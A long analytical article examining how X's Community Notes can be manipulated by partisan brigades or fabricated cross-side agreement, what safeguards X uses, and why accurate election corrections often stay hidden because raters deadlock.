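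More notes than usual disappeared from these posts after X displayed them. The group didn't always succeed, and Indicator acknowledges that the group's arguments weren't always wrong, so hiding some of the notes may have been justified. It is unclear who ran the accounts. The Conservative and Labour press offices and X had not answered Indicator's requests for comment when it published the analysis.

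It is also hard to tell how many notes disappeared because of these five accounts, since displayed notes often disappear anyway. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) tracked 43,782 notes that X displayed between November 2022 and June 2024 and found that 30.2 percent later lost their Helpful status. The risk was higher for notes on political posts and on posts by verified accounts or accounts with many followers. A prime minister's posts during an election should therefore lose a larger share of their notes than average even without a brigade, though notes on posts by right-leaning authors were somewhat less likely to disappear than notes on posts by left-leaning ones. The best test would be to rerun X's public code without the five accounts' votes and see which notes stay up.

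Chuai and colleagues also found that new ratings jump by 39 percent on average just after a note appears, and by 90 percent for notes that later disappear. People who usually agree with the note's author become more supportive, while those who usually disagree become more negative. These opponents gave only 7.9 percent of the ratings in the four hours before and after display. When the researchers reran the algorithm without the opponents' ratings, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

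This suggests that a small share of raters can get a displayed note hidden, but part of the result follows from the method, because removing the raters most likely to dislike a note will raise almost any note's score. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't distinguish between individual bias, ordinary partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation in their data.

### Why hiding a note is easier than promoting one

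Because a note needs support from both sides, each side can almost veto it. In the earlier example, 40 of 50 raters on each side called Note B helpful, which gave it a score of 0.50. If 17 more raters on one side voted against it, that side's approval would fall from 80 to about 60 percent and, ignoring regularization, the note's score would fall to just under the display threshold of 0.40. If the note had only 10 raters on each side, with 8 on each side in favor, four hostile votes would be enough.

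Promoting a note is harder than hiding one. If 80 percent of the group's own side and 40 percent of the other side find a note helpful, its score is 0.30, and extra votes from the group's side can never quite raise it to 0.40.

Some of X's other rules strengthen this veto. *Gaming Consensus* reports that a note must have at least four "helpful" ratings from each side before X displays it, so one side can block a note by ignoring it. R Street Institute describes another check that holds back notes whose early ratings are sharply polarized, even if they have dozens of mostly positive ratings. These rules make it harder for a partisan group to promote a bad note, but they don't protect good notes that the group opposes.

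### Simulating bad raters

Researchers who study real ratings don't know which notes deserved to appear or which raters were honest, so Truong and four colleagues at Indiana University simulated notes and raters in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They gave each of 20,000 notes a true helpfulness and viewpoint, and each of 10,750 raters a true leniency and viewpoint. They then used these values to generate about 1.84 million ratings with the Community Notes formula plus some randomness. The mix of ratings and the number per note and per rater matched X's real data.

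The researchers ran X's public code on the simulated ratings and compared its estimates with the true values. They counted a note as truly helpful if its true score was above 0.40 and its true viewpoint factor was between −0.5 and +0.5, which is X's basic display rule applied to the hidden numbers. They focused on two error rates:

- The suppression rate is the share of truly helpful notes that the algorithm doesn't publish.
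- The pollution rate is the share of published notes that aren't truly helpful.

If 300 of 1,000 notes are truly helpful and the algorithm publishes 180 of them along with 90 unhelpful ones, the suppression rate is 40 percent and the pollution rate is 33 percent. The algorithm publishes only 13 percent of the unhelpful notes, but they make up a third of what readers see because it publishes so few notes overall.

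When 2,000 honest raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish just 1.3 percent of the helpful notes, and only 7 percent of the notes it published were unhelpful. With realistic gaps in the ratings, it did much worse even though every rater was still honest. It failed to publish around 40 percent of the helpful notes in favorable conditions and more than 80 percent when raters varied a lot in leniency. When the notes themselves were highly polarized, almost 80 percent of those it published were unhelpful.

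Many of these mistakes were minor, since a note with a true score of 0.39 counts as unhelpful. In the baseline simulation, the published notes were on average only about 1 percent less helpful than the notes that should have been published.

The researchers then added bad raters, who rated most notes honestly but, without coordinating, voted against the truly helpful ones. When about 12 percent of raters always did this, the suppression and pollution rates both reached 100 percent, so the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. When the bad raters did it only about 70 percent of the time, they had to make up more than 20 percent of raters to have the same effect.

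In another version, the bad raters coordinated and voted only against helpful notes from one side. Suppression of the targeted notes began to rise when bad raters made up about 5 percent of all raters and reached 100 percent at about 20 percent. The share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from around 20 percent to around 1 percent, while notes from the other side were mostly unaffected. This attack would suit a political group better than disrupting the whole system, but it would also be easier to detect, because far fewer notes from the targeted side would be published.

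### Why the reputation filter fails

Community Notes is supposed to remove such people in its second scoring round, which drops raters whose past ratings differ too often from the final statuses. In the simulation, this filter caught nearly all the bad raters when there were few of them. It stopped working at about the point where the error rates reached 100 percent, because by then the bad raters were influencing the statuses used to judge them.

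If an attack gets eight of 20 good notes labeled Not Helpful, an honest rater who approved all 20 has matched only 12 outcomes and loses their vote. Raters who voted against the eight get credit for being right. In the runs with coordinated bad raters, most of the raters the filter removed were honest, even when it caught many of the bad ones.

The researchers blame the collapse on the filter's failure, but this is probably not the whole explanation. The results were largely the same when they switched the filter off, so it wasn't providing much protection.

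Another possible cause is that the algorithm learned the division between honest and bad raters as its main viewpoint axis. The simulated raters in these runs weren't divided into political camps, so this may have been the strongest division in the ratings. Helpful notes would then look as if only one side liked them, and bridging would hold them back. The algorithm's estimates of viewpoint did become less accurate as the number of bad raters grew, which is consistent with this explanation.

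Real political camps don't seem to help, though. When the researchers made raters polarized, or had them mostly rate notes from one side, coordinated bad raters needed to make up a smaller share of the population. Between 5 and 19 percent, depending on the conditions, was enough to suppress 90 percent of the targeted notes.

### How far the simulation applies to X

The real data used to build the simulation had about 1.15 million raters, so 12 percent would be about 138,000 people. Indicator presents the UK case as fitting the simulation's results, but five accounts are far less than 5 percent of all raters. The simulation shows what happens when bad raters are common everywhere, so it is weak evidence about a tiny group with a few chosen targets.

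Such a group could still be effective because it can concentrate its votes. In the smaller version of the Note B example, the four hostile votes were a sixth of the note's ratings, even though four people are a negligible share of X's contributors. The simulated bad raters couldn't choose which notes to rate, because the researchers assigned notes to them at random.

The simulated bad raters also had an unrealistic advantage because they knew each note's true helpfulness score. They voted against a note with a true score of 0.41 but rated one at 0.39 honestly. Real partisans can't see these scores and would probably vote against many bad notes too. Those votes would match the outcome and improve the partisans' records, so real partisans may not be easier to filter out.

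The simulation also defines "truly helpful" by the numbers used to generate the ratings, regardless of a note's accuracy, and tests whether the algorithm can recover those numbers. A false note that both camps liked would therefore count as helpful, and an accurate note that divided them could count as unhelpful.

The simulation included the reputation filter but published notes based only on their estimated scores and viewpoint factors, leaving out any checks that X applies to a note's status after scoring it. Most of those checks make it harder for a note to appear, so they might reduce the pollution rate but probably wouldn't reduce suppression.

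### Dependence on a few very active raters

On X, a small group can have a lot of influence by rating constantly. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) analyzed all the public data up to December 2025, about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people. About 20 percent of raters gave 80 percent of the ratings. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone rates equally often and approaches 1 if one person does all the rating, was 0.78. It rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.78 in 2022 and has stayed at about 0.8 since.

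These very active raters are also more partisan. For about 10 percent of the ratings, the researchers knew whether the post's author was a Democrat or a Republican, so they could count how often each rater sided with each party. The most active tenth of raters split into two distinct camps and leaned Republican overall, while less active raters were more mixed. Active raters also kept rating notes on the same authors' posts. The number of different authors they covered typically leveled off at around 430, compared with 970 if they had chosen posts at random.

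To see how much the results depend on these people, Nudo and colleagues removed the most active raters and reran X's code. Without the top 10, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes lost their Helpful status, or 3 percent. Another 7,768 notes were no longer Not Helpful. When the researchers removed 10,000 raters, the original and new lists of Not Helpful notes had a similarity of 69 percent, meaning that 69 percent of the notes on either list were on both. (The paper says that 10,000 people are about 0.007 percent of raters, but the correct figure is about 0.8 percent.)

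Removing 10 people out of 1.3 million made 3 percent of displayed notes disappear, but this doesn't show that those 10 did anything wrong. Very active volunteers may be the only people willing to rate obscure notes, so removing them could leave some notes with too few ratings. Deleting the same number of ratings at random would have shown how much of the change came from having less data. The researchers also switched off the rule that locks a note's status after two weeks. With that rule on, most of the older notes would have kept their status.

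X has a safeguard against this kind of dependence. According to *Gaming Consensus*, the system recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1 percent of raters, which would be about 1,300 people in Nudo and colleagues' data. If the new score is too low, the note needs more ratings before X displays it. This should stop a few very active raters from getting a note displayed by themselves. It doesn't protect good notes that they vote against, because the safeguard as described can only hold notes back, even if a note would score higher without their votes.

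### Rules that keep a displayed note in place

X also tries to stop notes from repeatedly appearing and disappearing. A note needs a score of about 0.40 to become Helpful but doesn't lose that status until its score falls below about 0.39. This margin prevents random changes from hiding a note, but it offers little protection against an attack. For Note B with 50 raters on each side, it raises the number of hostile votes needed to hide the note from 17 to 19. With 10 raters on each side, four votes are still enough.

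The two-week lock is more useful against a persistent group, which can't return later and vote down a displayed note. But misleading election posts cause most of their harm within days, and ratings surge as soon as a note appears, so attackers have plenty of time to act before the lock takes effect. The lock can also help them, because an accurate note they keep hidden for two weeks will probably stay hidden.

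Detecting coordinated accounts should help more against groups like the one in the UK. Social Media Today quotes X as saying that when the algorithm finds unusual correlations in ratings, it stops those ratings from helping a note become Helpful. That wording covers only promotion, but *Gaming Consensus* says the system can also drop correlated ratings entirely, which would cancel hostile votes as well. Five accounts that keep voting the same way on the same notes are a fairly obvious pattern. However, honest partisans can produce the same pattern, and dropping their ratings would silence people who have done nothing wrong.

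### Elon Musk's claim that governments were gaming the system

In February 2025, X's owner, Elon Musk, claimed that Community Notes was "increasingly being gamed by governments & legacy media" and said he was working to fix it. Donald Trump had recently said that only 4 percent of Ukrainians approved of President Volodymyr Zelensky, and notes had appeared correcting posts that repeated the figure. Columbia Journalism Review reported that some of Musk's own posts had temporarily received notes too.

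The Washington Examiner's *Musk accuses governments of manipulating X Community Notes* (2025) reports that Musk was responding to a post disputing a note that cited a poll putting Zelensky's approval at 57 percent. The post argued that the institute behind the poll was too close to the Ukrainian government and received American government funding. The Star's *Elon Musk vows to ‘fix’ X feature over Ukraine and Zelenskyy* (2025) quotes Musk calling it "utterly obvious" that a poll controlled by Zelensky wasn't credible.

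Even if the poll was unreliable, that wouldn't show that anyone had manipulated the ratings, because raters on both sides could honestly have trusted a bad source. Columbia Journalism Review said Musk made his claim without evidence. Manipulation would have been harder here than in the UK case, because the supposed culprits would have needed approval from both sides to make the notes appear. X publishes the ratings, so Musk could have pointed to accounts that voted together on the Zelensky notes if he had found any.

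## Fabricated agreement and the use of randomly chosen raters

Getting a bad note displayed on X is harder than hiding a good one, because a note needs approval from both sides. A group can try to get around this by making some of its own accounts look like its opponents' accounts. *Gaming Consensus*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper by three Stanford researchers and four members of X's Community Notes team, measures how well this could work and describes a defense that X deployed before publication. The tests were run offline on public data and manipulated no notes on the live site, and the paper doesn't report that anyone has used the method there.

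### One group on both sides

Community Notes infers viewpoints from past ratings, which works reasonably well for people who rate honestly. But whoever controls an account also controls its rating history. If one person rates notes like a conservative with one account and like a progressive with another, the algorithm will place the two accounts on opposite sides. When both accounts later approve the same note, the algorithm treats this as agreement between opponents.

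Suppose the earlier note that scored 0.30, with support from 80 percent of one side and 40 percent of the other, has ten raters on each side. Ignoring regularization, six new accounts that seem to belong to the second side, all approving the note, would raise that side's approval to about 63 percent and the score to 0.41, just over the display threshold.

To check that accounts could be placed in this way, the researchers simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes. They aimed to spread the accounts' viewpoint factors evenly from −0.5 to +0.5. When they refitted the model, the factors ranged from −0.4 to 0.4, which is narrower than the range of real raters but wide enough to look like a varied group of people.

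X's 48-hour delay in publishing ratings offers little protection. It prevents an attacker from seeing how a new note is scoring, but the researchers' model, trained on older notes, predicted a note's score and viewpoint factor from the text alone with moderate accuracy.

### How many notes a few ratings could lift

The researchers next estimated how many ratings it would take to push each note over the threshold. They used notes less than two weeks old, whose status was not yet locked on X. For each note, a program added the single rating that would raise the score most, recalculated it, and repeated this until the score passed 0.40.

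The results depend on how extreme the attackers' accounts can look. The table shows the share of notes that fewer than ten added ratings could lift, first with accounts limited to the range the simulated accounts reached, then with accounts across the wider range found among real raters.

| Notes with a score below | Factors from −0.4 to 0.4 | Factors from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (Not Helpful) | 0% | 0% |
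| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (the display threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's abstract gives a figure of 10.7 percent for notes below the median, but 7.0 percent is better supported because the researchers never showed that an attacker's accounts could reach factors of −1 or 1. The difference affects the conclusion only modestly. The accounts don't need to be placed very precisely. When the researchers randomly moved each one by up to 0.15, the number of ratings needed changed by at most one in 99 percent of cases.

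Most of the notes at risk were already fairly close to the threshold. With the wider range, the figures imply that fewer than ten ratings could lift more than half of the notes scoring between 0.24 and 0.40. Some of these notes may be accurate but short of ratings, so displaying them would do little harm. No note with a score low enough for Not Helpful could be lifted this way, which suggests that clear rejection by honest raters is a good defense against a small group trying to get a note displayed.

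However, a low score doesn't mean a note is false. The researchers describe notes below the median as lower quality, but they measured quality by the algorithm's score and didn't check the notes' accuracy. A misleading note that opponents haven't yet noticed could score 0.35.

The percentages in the table could be somewhat too low, because a program that picks the best rating one step at a time can miss a smaller combination that would work.

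### A "Not Helpful" rating that raises the score

The researchers also found that rating a note "not helpful" can sometimes raise its score, because the algorithm fits a line to each note's ratings and uses the line's height at zero as the score.

Suppose ten raters at −0.5 all call a note helpful, and nobody else has rated it. The algorithm has no way to separate the note's quality from its appeal to their side, so it attributes the ratings partly to each. Using the 2022 penalties and the paper's average values for μ and leniency (0.17 each), the line slopes down toward the other side and the note scores about 0.28.

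Then someone at −1, further out on the same side, rates the note "not helpful." If partisanship explained the note's support, this person should have liked it even more than the others did. The new rating pulls down the far left end of the line, so the line becomes almost flat and its height at zero, which is the note's score, rises to about 0.50. A "helpful" rating from the same person would have raised the score to only about 0.33.

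A vote against a note can help it only when the existing raters are tightly clustered on one side and the new rater is further out in the same direction. The researchers call this effect arguably undesirable. The note in this example still wouldn't appear on X, because it has no supporters on the other side.

### From $30 to $3,000 per note

To compare possible defenses, the researchers wrote down what it would cost to manipulate a single note:

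C = c_m + n_v · n_a · c_a + n_v · c_v

- c_m is the cost of training a model to predict how notes will score.
- n_v is the number of ratings needed to lift the note.
- n_a is the number of accounts the attacker needs for each of those ratings.
- c_a is the cost of keeping an account.
- c_v is the cost of casting one rating.

They estimate the training cost at about zero. An account costs about $3 a month for a prepaid phone plan, since X requires a verified number. A rating costs about 5 cents, the price of ten seconds' work at California's minimum wage. Ten ratings, each from a separate account, therefore cost 10 × $3 + 10 × $0.05, or $30.50, which is less than the price of two bought reviews in the Amazon example.

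This estimate is probably too low for a first attack. It counts only one month of phone plans, although X requires accounts to be at least six months old. It also leaves out the cost of the ratings that give each account its apparent viewpoint. If an attacker paid for all six months and made 100 earlier ratings per account, as in the simulation, each account would cost $23 and the total would be $230.50. Using the same ten accounts on 20 notes would bring the cost back down to $12 per note.

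Under either estimate, nearly all of the money goes on accounts, so the best defense forces an attacker to need many more of them. If X let only a random 1 percent of contributors rate each note, an attacker would need about 1,000 accounts to have ten chosen on average. The cost would rise about a hundredfold, from $30.50 to $3,000.50, or from $230.50 to about $23,000 using the fuller estimate.

Random selection also makes the system harder to attack as more honest people join. When X picks a note's raters at random, a group's expected share of them is its share of all eligible contributors. If contributors could instead choose which notes to rate, ten accounts could all rate the same note, however many honest contributors there were.

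A well-funded government could still pay $23,000 to get a note onto an important post. Creating 1,000 accounts without X noticing would be harder, and the cost model doesn't include the risk of being caught. It also uses the same price for every account, though an attacker who bought phone numbers in bulk might get a discount.

### Checking the score against solicited ratings

Contributors on X can still rate any note they come across, and the algorithm uses all of those ratings to calculate the main score. Restricting voting to a random sample would have meant throwing most of them away. X also asks contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed called "Needs Your Help." Population sampling recalculates the score from these solicited ratings alone and blocks the note if the result is much lower.

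According to Community Notes' documentation, the check applies only when a note has at least eight sampled ratings, including at least two from each side. X then withholds the note if its sampled score is at most 0.3 and the main score is more than 0.15 higher.

| Main score | Sampled score | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.22 | Blocked |
| 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.14 | Can appear |
| 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.32 | Blocked |
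| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Can appear |

This check should work well against a group that pushes a poor note far above the score honest raters would give it. It does less for notes near the threshold. If the sampled raters give a note 0.26 and a group raises the main score to 0.40, the gap is only 0.14 and the note can appear. The check mainly protects against notes that honest raters would score below about 0.25, close to the median of 0.24. Most of the notes that a few ratings could lift over the threshold have higher scores than that.

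The larger weakness is that many notes won't have enough sampled ratings. Only about half the notes in the researchers' data had 26 or more ratings of any kind. If X solicited a third of a note's ratings, the note would need 24 ratings in total to have eight sampled ones. A new note on a breaking story might have far fewer, and under the documented conditions it can appear without passing the check.

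Eight ratings also give a rather noisy score. Suppose a note's leftover ratings average 0.42 and the regularization penalty is 3, as in the earlier example. The note would score 0.41 with 100 ratings but 0.31 with eight, because regularization lowers a score more when there are fewer ratings. If one of those eight people chose "not helpful" instead of "helpful," the score would fall to 0.21 and X would block the note, even though nobody had manipulated the ratings. Requiring more ratings would reduce these mistakes but leave even more notes unchecked.

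Solicited raters also aren't a random sample of contributors, because people choose whether to respond. Suppose X asks 1,000 contributors at random, and ten of them belong to a brigade. If all ten respond but only 5 percent of the others do, the brigade makes up about 17 percent of those who rate the note, up from 1 percent of those X asked.

Finally, *Gaming Consensus* describes using population sampling only to block notes, so it does not protect notes from being voted down. The researchers repeated their calculation for notes already above the threshold and found that a handful of hostile ratings could bring many of them below it. In principle, comparing the sampled score with the main one could help here too, since a much higher sampled score would suggest that a group is voting the note down.

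Raters on X can also attach tags explaining their vote, such as "Sources not included or unreliable." A note that receives many negative tags needs a score of 0.50 instead of 0.40 to be shown. This rule should keep out some badly sourced notes that a group has promoted, but it may also let hostile raters who use these tags keep a good note hidden with fewer votes.

### Accounts that move together

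Among other safeguards, X requires a minimum number of "helpful" ratings from each side. This rule stops an ordinary partisan brigade whose members all appear to be on the same side. But an attacker who has placed accounts on both sides can supply the ratings from each, so the researchers estimate that the rule adds at most a few ratings to the number the attacker needs.

Correlated-rater detection is a better match for the attack. X can discard ratings that are unusually similar, and it can also recalculate scores without them to see which notes change a lot. In May 2025 X extended the system to look for coordination between note writers and raters. Social Media Today interpreted the change as treating coordinated ratings as coming from one user, which goes further than X's announcement did.

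Accounts should become easier to detect each time a group reuses them. Ten people who approve the same note once don't stand out, because honest raters do this constantly. If the same ten approve 20 obscure notes within a few hours of each other, coincidence is much less likely. Reuse reduced the fuller cost estimate from about $230 per note to $12, and an attacker who has to replace the accounts regularly, or make their behavior more varied, loses much of that saving.

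Rescoring notes without the most active 0.1 percent of raters also helps only against heavy reuse of accounts, since ten accounts with a hundred ratings each are not nearly active enough to be excluded.

The safeguards therefore work better against a long campaign than against a single attack. An attacker who cares about only one note, perhaps on a post about a candidate the day before an election, could accept losing every account afterward. Population sampling is the only one of these defenses designed to make a single attack much harder, and it works only if enough solicited ratings arrive in time.

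### How much the results show about X

*Gaming Consensus* tested the core algorithm without these safeguards, so its percentages don't show how many notes someone could manipulate on X today. The test was also static, meaning that only the attacker added ratings. Chuai and colleagues found that a note displayed on X attracts new ratings, some from people who dislike it. An attacker would have to keep outvoting these critics, although a false note on a breaking story might mislead readers even if it were displayed for only a few hours.

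The evidence for the defense is weaker than the evidence for the attack. The researchers calculated how many notes were vulnerable but did not report running the same attack with population sampling switched on. They also did not report how many notes the check has blocked or how many of those deserved to appear. The hundredfold increase comes from a cost model in which only sampled contributors can vote. X still lets everyone vote and checks the result against a sample, so the increase could be much smaller in practice.

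Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, and Nikil Selvam, the lead researcher, had been an intern on the team. They had a reason to present X's response favorably, so the lack of results for it is a real gap. But they published a fairly embarrassing weakness in their employer's product, and X releases the code and data that outsiders need to check the main figures. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, by researchers outside X, also found the core algorithm vulnerable, though it tested bad raters who voted against good notes rather than raters who fabricated agreement.

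### Openness, speed and security

Publishing the ratings and code makes attacks easier. An attacker can use them to work out where accounts stand and how new notes are likely to score, and the researchers see no way to make this much harder without giving up some transparency. X is also open about its safeguards. In its announcement of the 2025 update, X contrasted the method with shadow bans and said it uses only open, public data (quoted in BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system*, 2025). Both honest contributors and members of a brigade can therefore find out why the system ignored their ratings.

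X's rules prohibit coordinated manipulation, and its developer terms prohibit outsiders from training models on the text of notes. These rules give X grounds to suspend accounts it catches, but they are unlikely to deter someone who expects to discard the accounts.

Meta may face the same problem with less outside scrutiny. Its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), a submission to the Oversight Board, says the company initially built its system using X's open-source algorithm, which considers each contributor's rating history. It combines separate measures of helpfulness and consensus into one score. If Meta still infers disagreement from past ratings, the weakness probably remains, because account holders can choose those ratings. Sharing less data makes it harder for attackers to predict scores, but also harder for independent researchers to find flaws and test fixes.

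Most of the other defenses the researchers considered would delay notes or exclude honest people. Stricter identity checks would make accounts harder to get, but would shut out contributors who can't pass them. Tests to confirm that a rater is human would add work to every rating. A higher display threshold or a larger minimum number of ratings would make attacks harder but delay good notes.

Population sampling avoids some of this because everyone can keep rating and X doesn't have to wait for the sample. X could close the gap for new notes by requiring eight solicited ratings before displaying them, but more people would then see misleading posts before accurate notes appeared. As a compromise, X could require those ratings only when a note has unusually few established raters or a suspicious burst of support. X already delays some notes for up to three hours because of such bursts, which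 would give it time to ask more contributors.

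## Election falsehoods that raters could not agree to correct

Accurate notes can stay hidden even when nobody manipulates the ratings. If one political camp sincerely rejects a correction, Community Notes leaves it at Needs More Ratings, however good the evidence is.

### The Los Angeles ballot update

Los Angeles held a mayoral primary on June 2, 2026. In the following days, posts on X claimed that a late update had added 24,000 votes and that Spencer Pratt, the main conservative candidate, had received none of them. One of these posts got 4.6 million views, and Elon Musk boosted accounts that made the claim.

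The rumor began with a lag in the Associated Press's automated results feed. On the night of June 3, the feed added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates, including Nithya Raman and the incumbent, Karen Bass. Sixty seconds later, it added the votes for Pratt's group. Pratt gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than Bass (12,850) or Raman (9,521), but someone had taken a screenshot during the minute in between.

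This was easy to check. The county published its results, and the Trump administration's own US attorney in Los Angeles reviewed the records and said every candidate had received votes in every update.

DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts that made the claim and had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, and eight argued that it was true. None of the 60 reached Helpful status. A dashboard that separates deadlocked notes from those with too few ratings classified nearly all of them as deadlocked, so a shortage of ratings doesn't seem to be the reason.

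DiResta, who has studied rumors in several elections, concludes that partisan disagreement can block a basic fact-check. The scoring formula makes this plausible. If μ and leniency add up to 0.3, as in the earlier examples, and 90 percent of one side finds a correction helpful, half of the other side must too for the note to score 0.40. If only 20 percent do, it scores 0.25, and even unanimous support from the first side would raise the score only to 0.30.

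But DiResta's analysis used the notes and their status histories, not individual ratings, so it doesn't establish how conservative raters voted or rule out a coordinated group. Honest disagreement seems more likely, since a rumor that millions of people have seen and many want to believe can go uncorrected without any coordination. The data are from June 10, before X's two-week lock, so a few notes could have appeared later, though probably too late for most readers.

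Requiring agreement also kept bad notes off these posts. For a post with 2.9 million views, X's own AI tool drafted a note that treated the screenshot as confirmation that Pratt had received no votes, and that note didn't appear either.

### NewsGuard's 93.1 percent

On October 21, 2026, NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, reported that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1 percent of false claims about the US midterms. NewsGuard identified dozens of posts making such claims, and only 13 had a note, according to the Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Musk had advanced at least four of the claims, and none of his posts doing so had a note.

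IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that 93.1 percent of the posts in the sample went unflagged. The share is slightly lower when counted by falsehood, with posts spreading 23 of 27 falsehoods, or 85 percent, going unflagged. If the 13 posts with notes are the remaining 6.9 percent, NewsGuard examined about 188 posts.

Press coverage doesn't make clear what period the study of notes covered or how its posts were selected. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) points out that the news agency AFP's report gave no sample size, dates or calculation method. NewsGuard also runs an election tracker, which by October 19 had counted 382 appearances of 27 false claims on 12 platforms, with 55 percent of the appearances on X. The study's posts may have come from this tracker, but the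 tracker's figures don't show how many posts the study examined.

The 93.1 percent figure depends heavily on how NewsGuard chose the posts. If it looked for the most popular examples, many would come from prominent political accounts, whose posts rarely get notes. The figure also combines posts for which nobody wrote a note, posts whose notes had too few ratings, and posts whose notes divided raters. More writers would help with the first group and more raters with the second, but neither would necessarily help with the third. The figure also doesn't show whether professional fact-checkers would have reached more of these posts.

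### Why divisive notes fail in 13 countries

A much larger study suggests that deadlock is common during elections. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) analyzed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings from before March 2025 to find out whether the algorithm's single viewpoint axis matches real political divisions outside the United States.

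The researchers needed a measure of ideology that didn't depend on the ratings, so they looked at which politicians people followed. They collected accounts that followed at least three members of a national legislature, then used correspondence analysis, a statistical method, to place accounts close together if they followed similar politicians. An expert survey of political parties let them convert these positions into scores for left-right ideology and for hostility toward elites. In 13 countries, at least a thousand accounts with known positions had written posts that received proposed notes.

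The researchers refitted X's model and compared each note's viewpoint factor with the politics of the post's writer. In the US, 95.0 percent of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a negative factor, and 94.6 percent of notes on posts by Democratic members had a positive one. Across the 13 countries, given one note with each sign, you could use the politics of the posts' writers to identify which was which about 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The figure ranged from 73 percent in Israel to 85 percent in Poland.

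This is fairly good evidence that one axis captures the main political divide in each country, although in Japan and Brazil that divide also involves attitudes toward elites. This also explains why Bouchaud and Ramaciotti say the system under-moderates divisive content by design. The algorithm discounts support for a note when raters' viewpoints can explain that support, and on the most divisive subjects viewpoint explains most of the ratings. Estimating viewpoints more accurately wouldn't fix this. X decides how much to leave unresolved when it sets the display threshold and the strength of regularization.

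For each of four elections, the researchers compared election-related notes with all notes from a month before the vote to a week after.

| Election | Election notes that became Helpful | All notes that became Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| UK general, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| French legislative, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| German federal, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Notes about scams, fraud and impersonation became Helpful far more often, at 39 percent. Of the posts with proposed notes, 3 percent of Musk's and less than 0.1 percent of those from Kamala Harris's campaign received a Helpful note.

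Bouchaud and Ramaciotti didn't check whether the election notes were accurate, so some of the gap could be because people write worse notes about politics. Sourcing seems to matter, since 21.3 percent of US notes that cited professional fact-checkers became Helpful, well above the average. But fact-checkers may also choose claims that are easier to settle.

### How few notes appear, and how late

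Of all the notes arguing that a post was misleading, 11.97 percent became Helpful, 2.81 percent became Not Helpful, and 85.22 percent remained unresolved.

The share of notes rated Helpful has probably changed little. In R Street Institute's data for September 2025 through March 2026, it was 9.6 percent of 423,915 notes, but that total includes notes arguing that a post is fine, and X never displays those notes. Without them, the share is at most about 11.5 percent. Among political notes written by people, only 5.7 percent became Helpful.

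Successful notes often appear late. In early 2025, half of them became Helpful within 4 hours and 47 minutes of being submitted, but the median time from the original post to Helpful status was 15 hours and 17 minutes. Most of the delay therefore seems to come before anyone submits the successful note, and AI writers might shorten that wait. With a 15-hour delay, the correction to a false claim about polling hours posted on the morning of an election would appear after the polls close.

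R Street measured how long notes took to get from submission to a first verdict of Helpful or Not Helpful. The median for human-written notes was 6.3 hours, and the slowest tenth of all notes took about 45 hours or more. By early 2026 the monthly median had fallen to around 5 hours.

### What displayed notes achieve

When a note does appear, it seems to reduce sharing considerably. According to EconoTimes, a *Nature Communications* study of 237,180 repost chains from October 2022 to June 2024 found that displaying a note cut later spread by 61.2 percent on average. The estimated reduction in total engagement across the system was only 14.9 percent, and much of the difference could be because notes appear late. If a post has already received three quarters of its reposts when the note appears, cutting the rest by 61 percent lowers the total by about 15 percent. Notes also had a weaker effect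 on political posts and prominent accounts.

Other results are mixed. Engadget's *X’s Community Notes feature has one job* (2024) mentions research in which notes increased post deletions by 80 percent. But *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team that had estimated a 61 percent reduction later found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Both findings could be right if notes work but usually come too late.

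The evidence on accuracy is also fairly favorable. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite independent research in which displayed notes agreed closely with expert fact-checkers. Borenstein and colleagues found links to fact-checkers in 7 percent of English-language notes rated Helpful and 1 percent of those rated Not Helpful, which suggests that raters reward good sources. The requirement for agreement can also keep a damaging mistake from being approved. Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed note that wrongly dated an MSNBC clip of a recent protest to 2017. Raters never approved it, but screenshots of it spread and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the error.

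Borenstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found notes more trustworthy than bare warnings such as "Checked by fact-checkers," regardless of their politics. Some of that advantage may come from the notes' explanations rather than their community origins. In Twitter's April 2022 survey, Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to find notes helpful.

Defenders of the system argue that a missing note does less harm than a partisan one. If a bad note does nine times as much harm as a good note does good, X should display a note only when it is more than 90 percent likely to be good. A ratio that high could be realistic, because a few partisan notes could lead half the audience to distrust all the others, including warnings about scams. DiResta (2026) agrees in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that people who distrust institutions can see a crowd's corrections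 as legitimate.

This argument works best if the missing notes are about unrelated subjects. In Los Angeles, all 29 posts supported the same false story about a stolen election, so the harm from leaving them uncorrected could add up, much like the harm from partisan notes.

### Whose posts get notes

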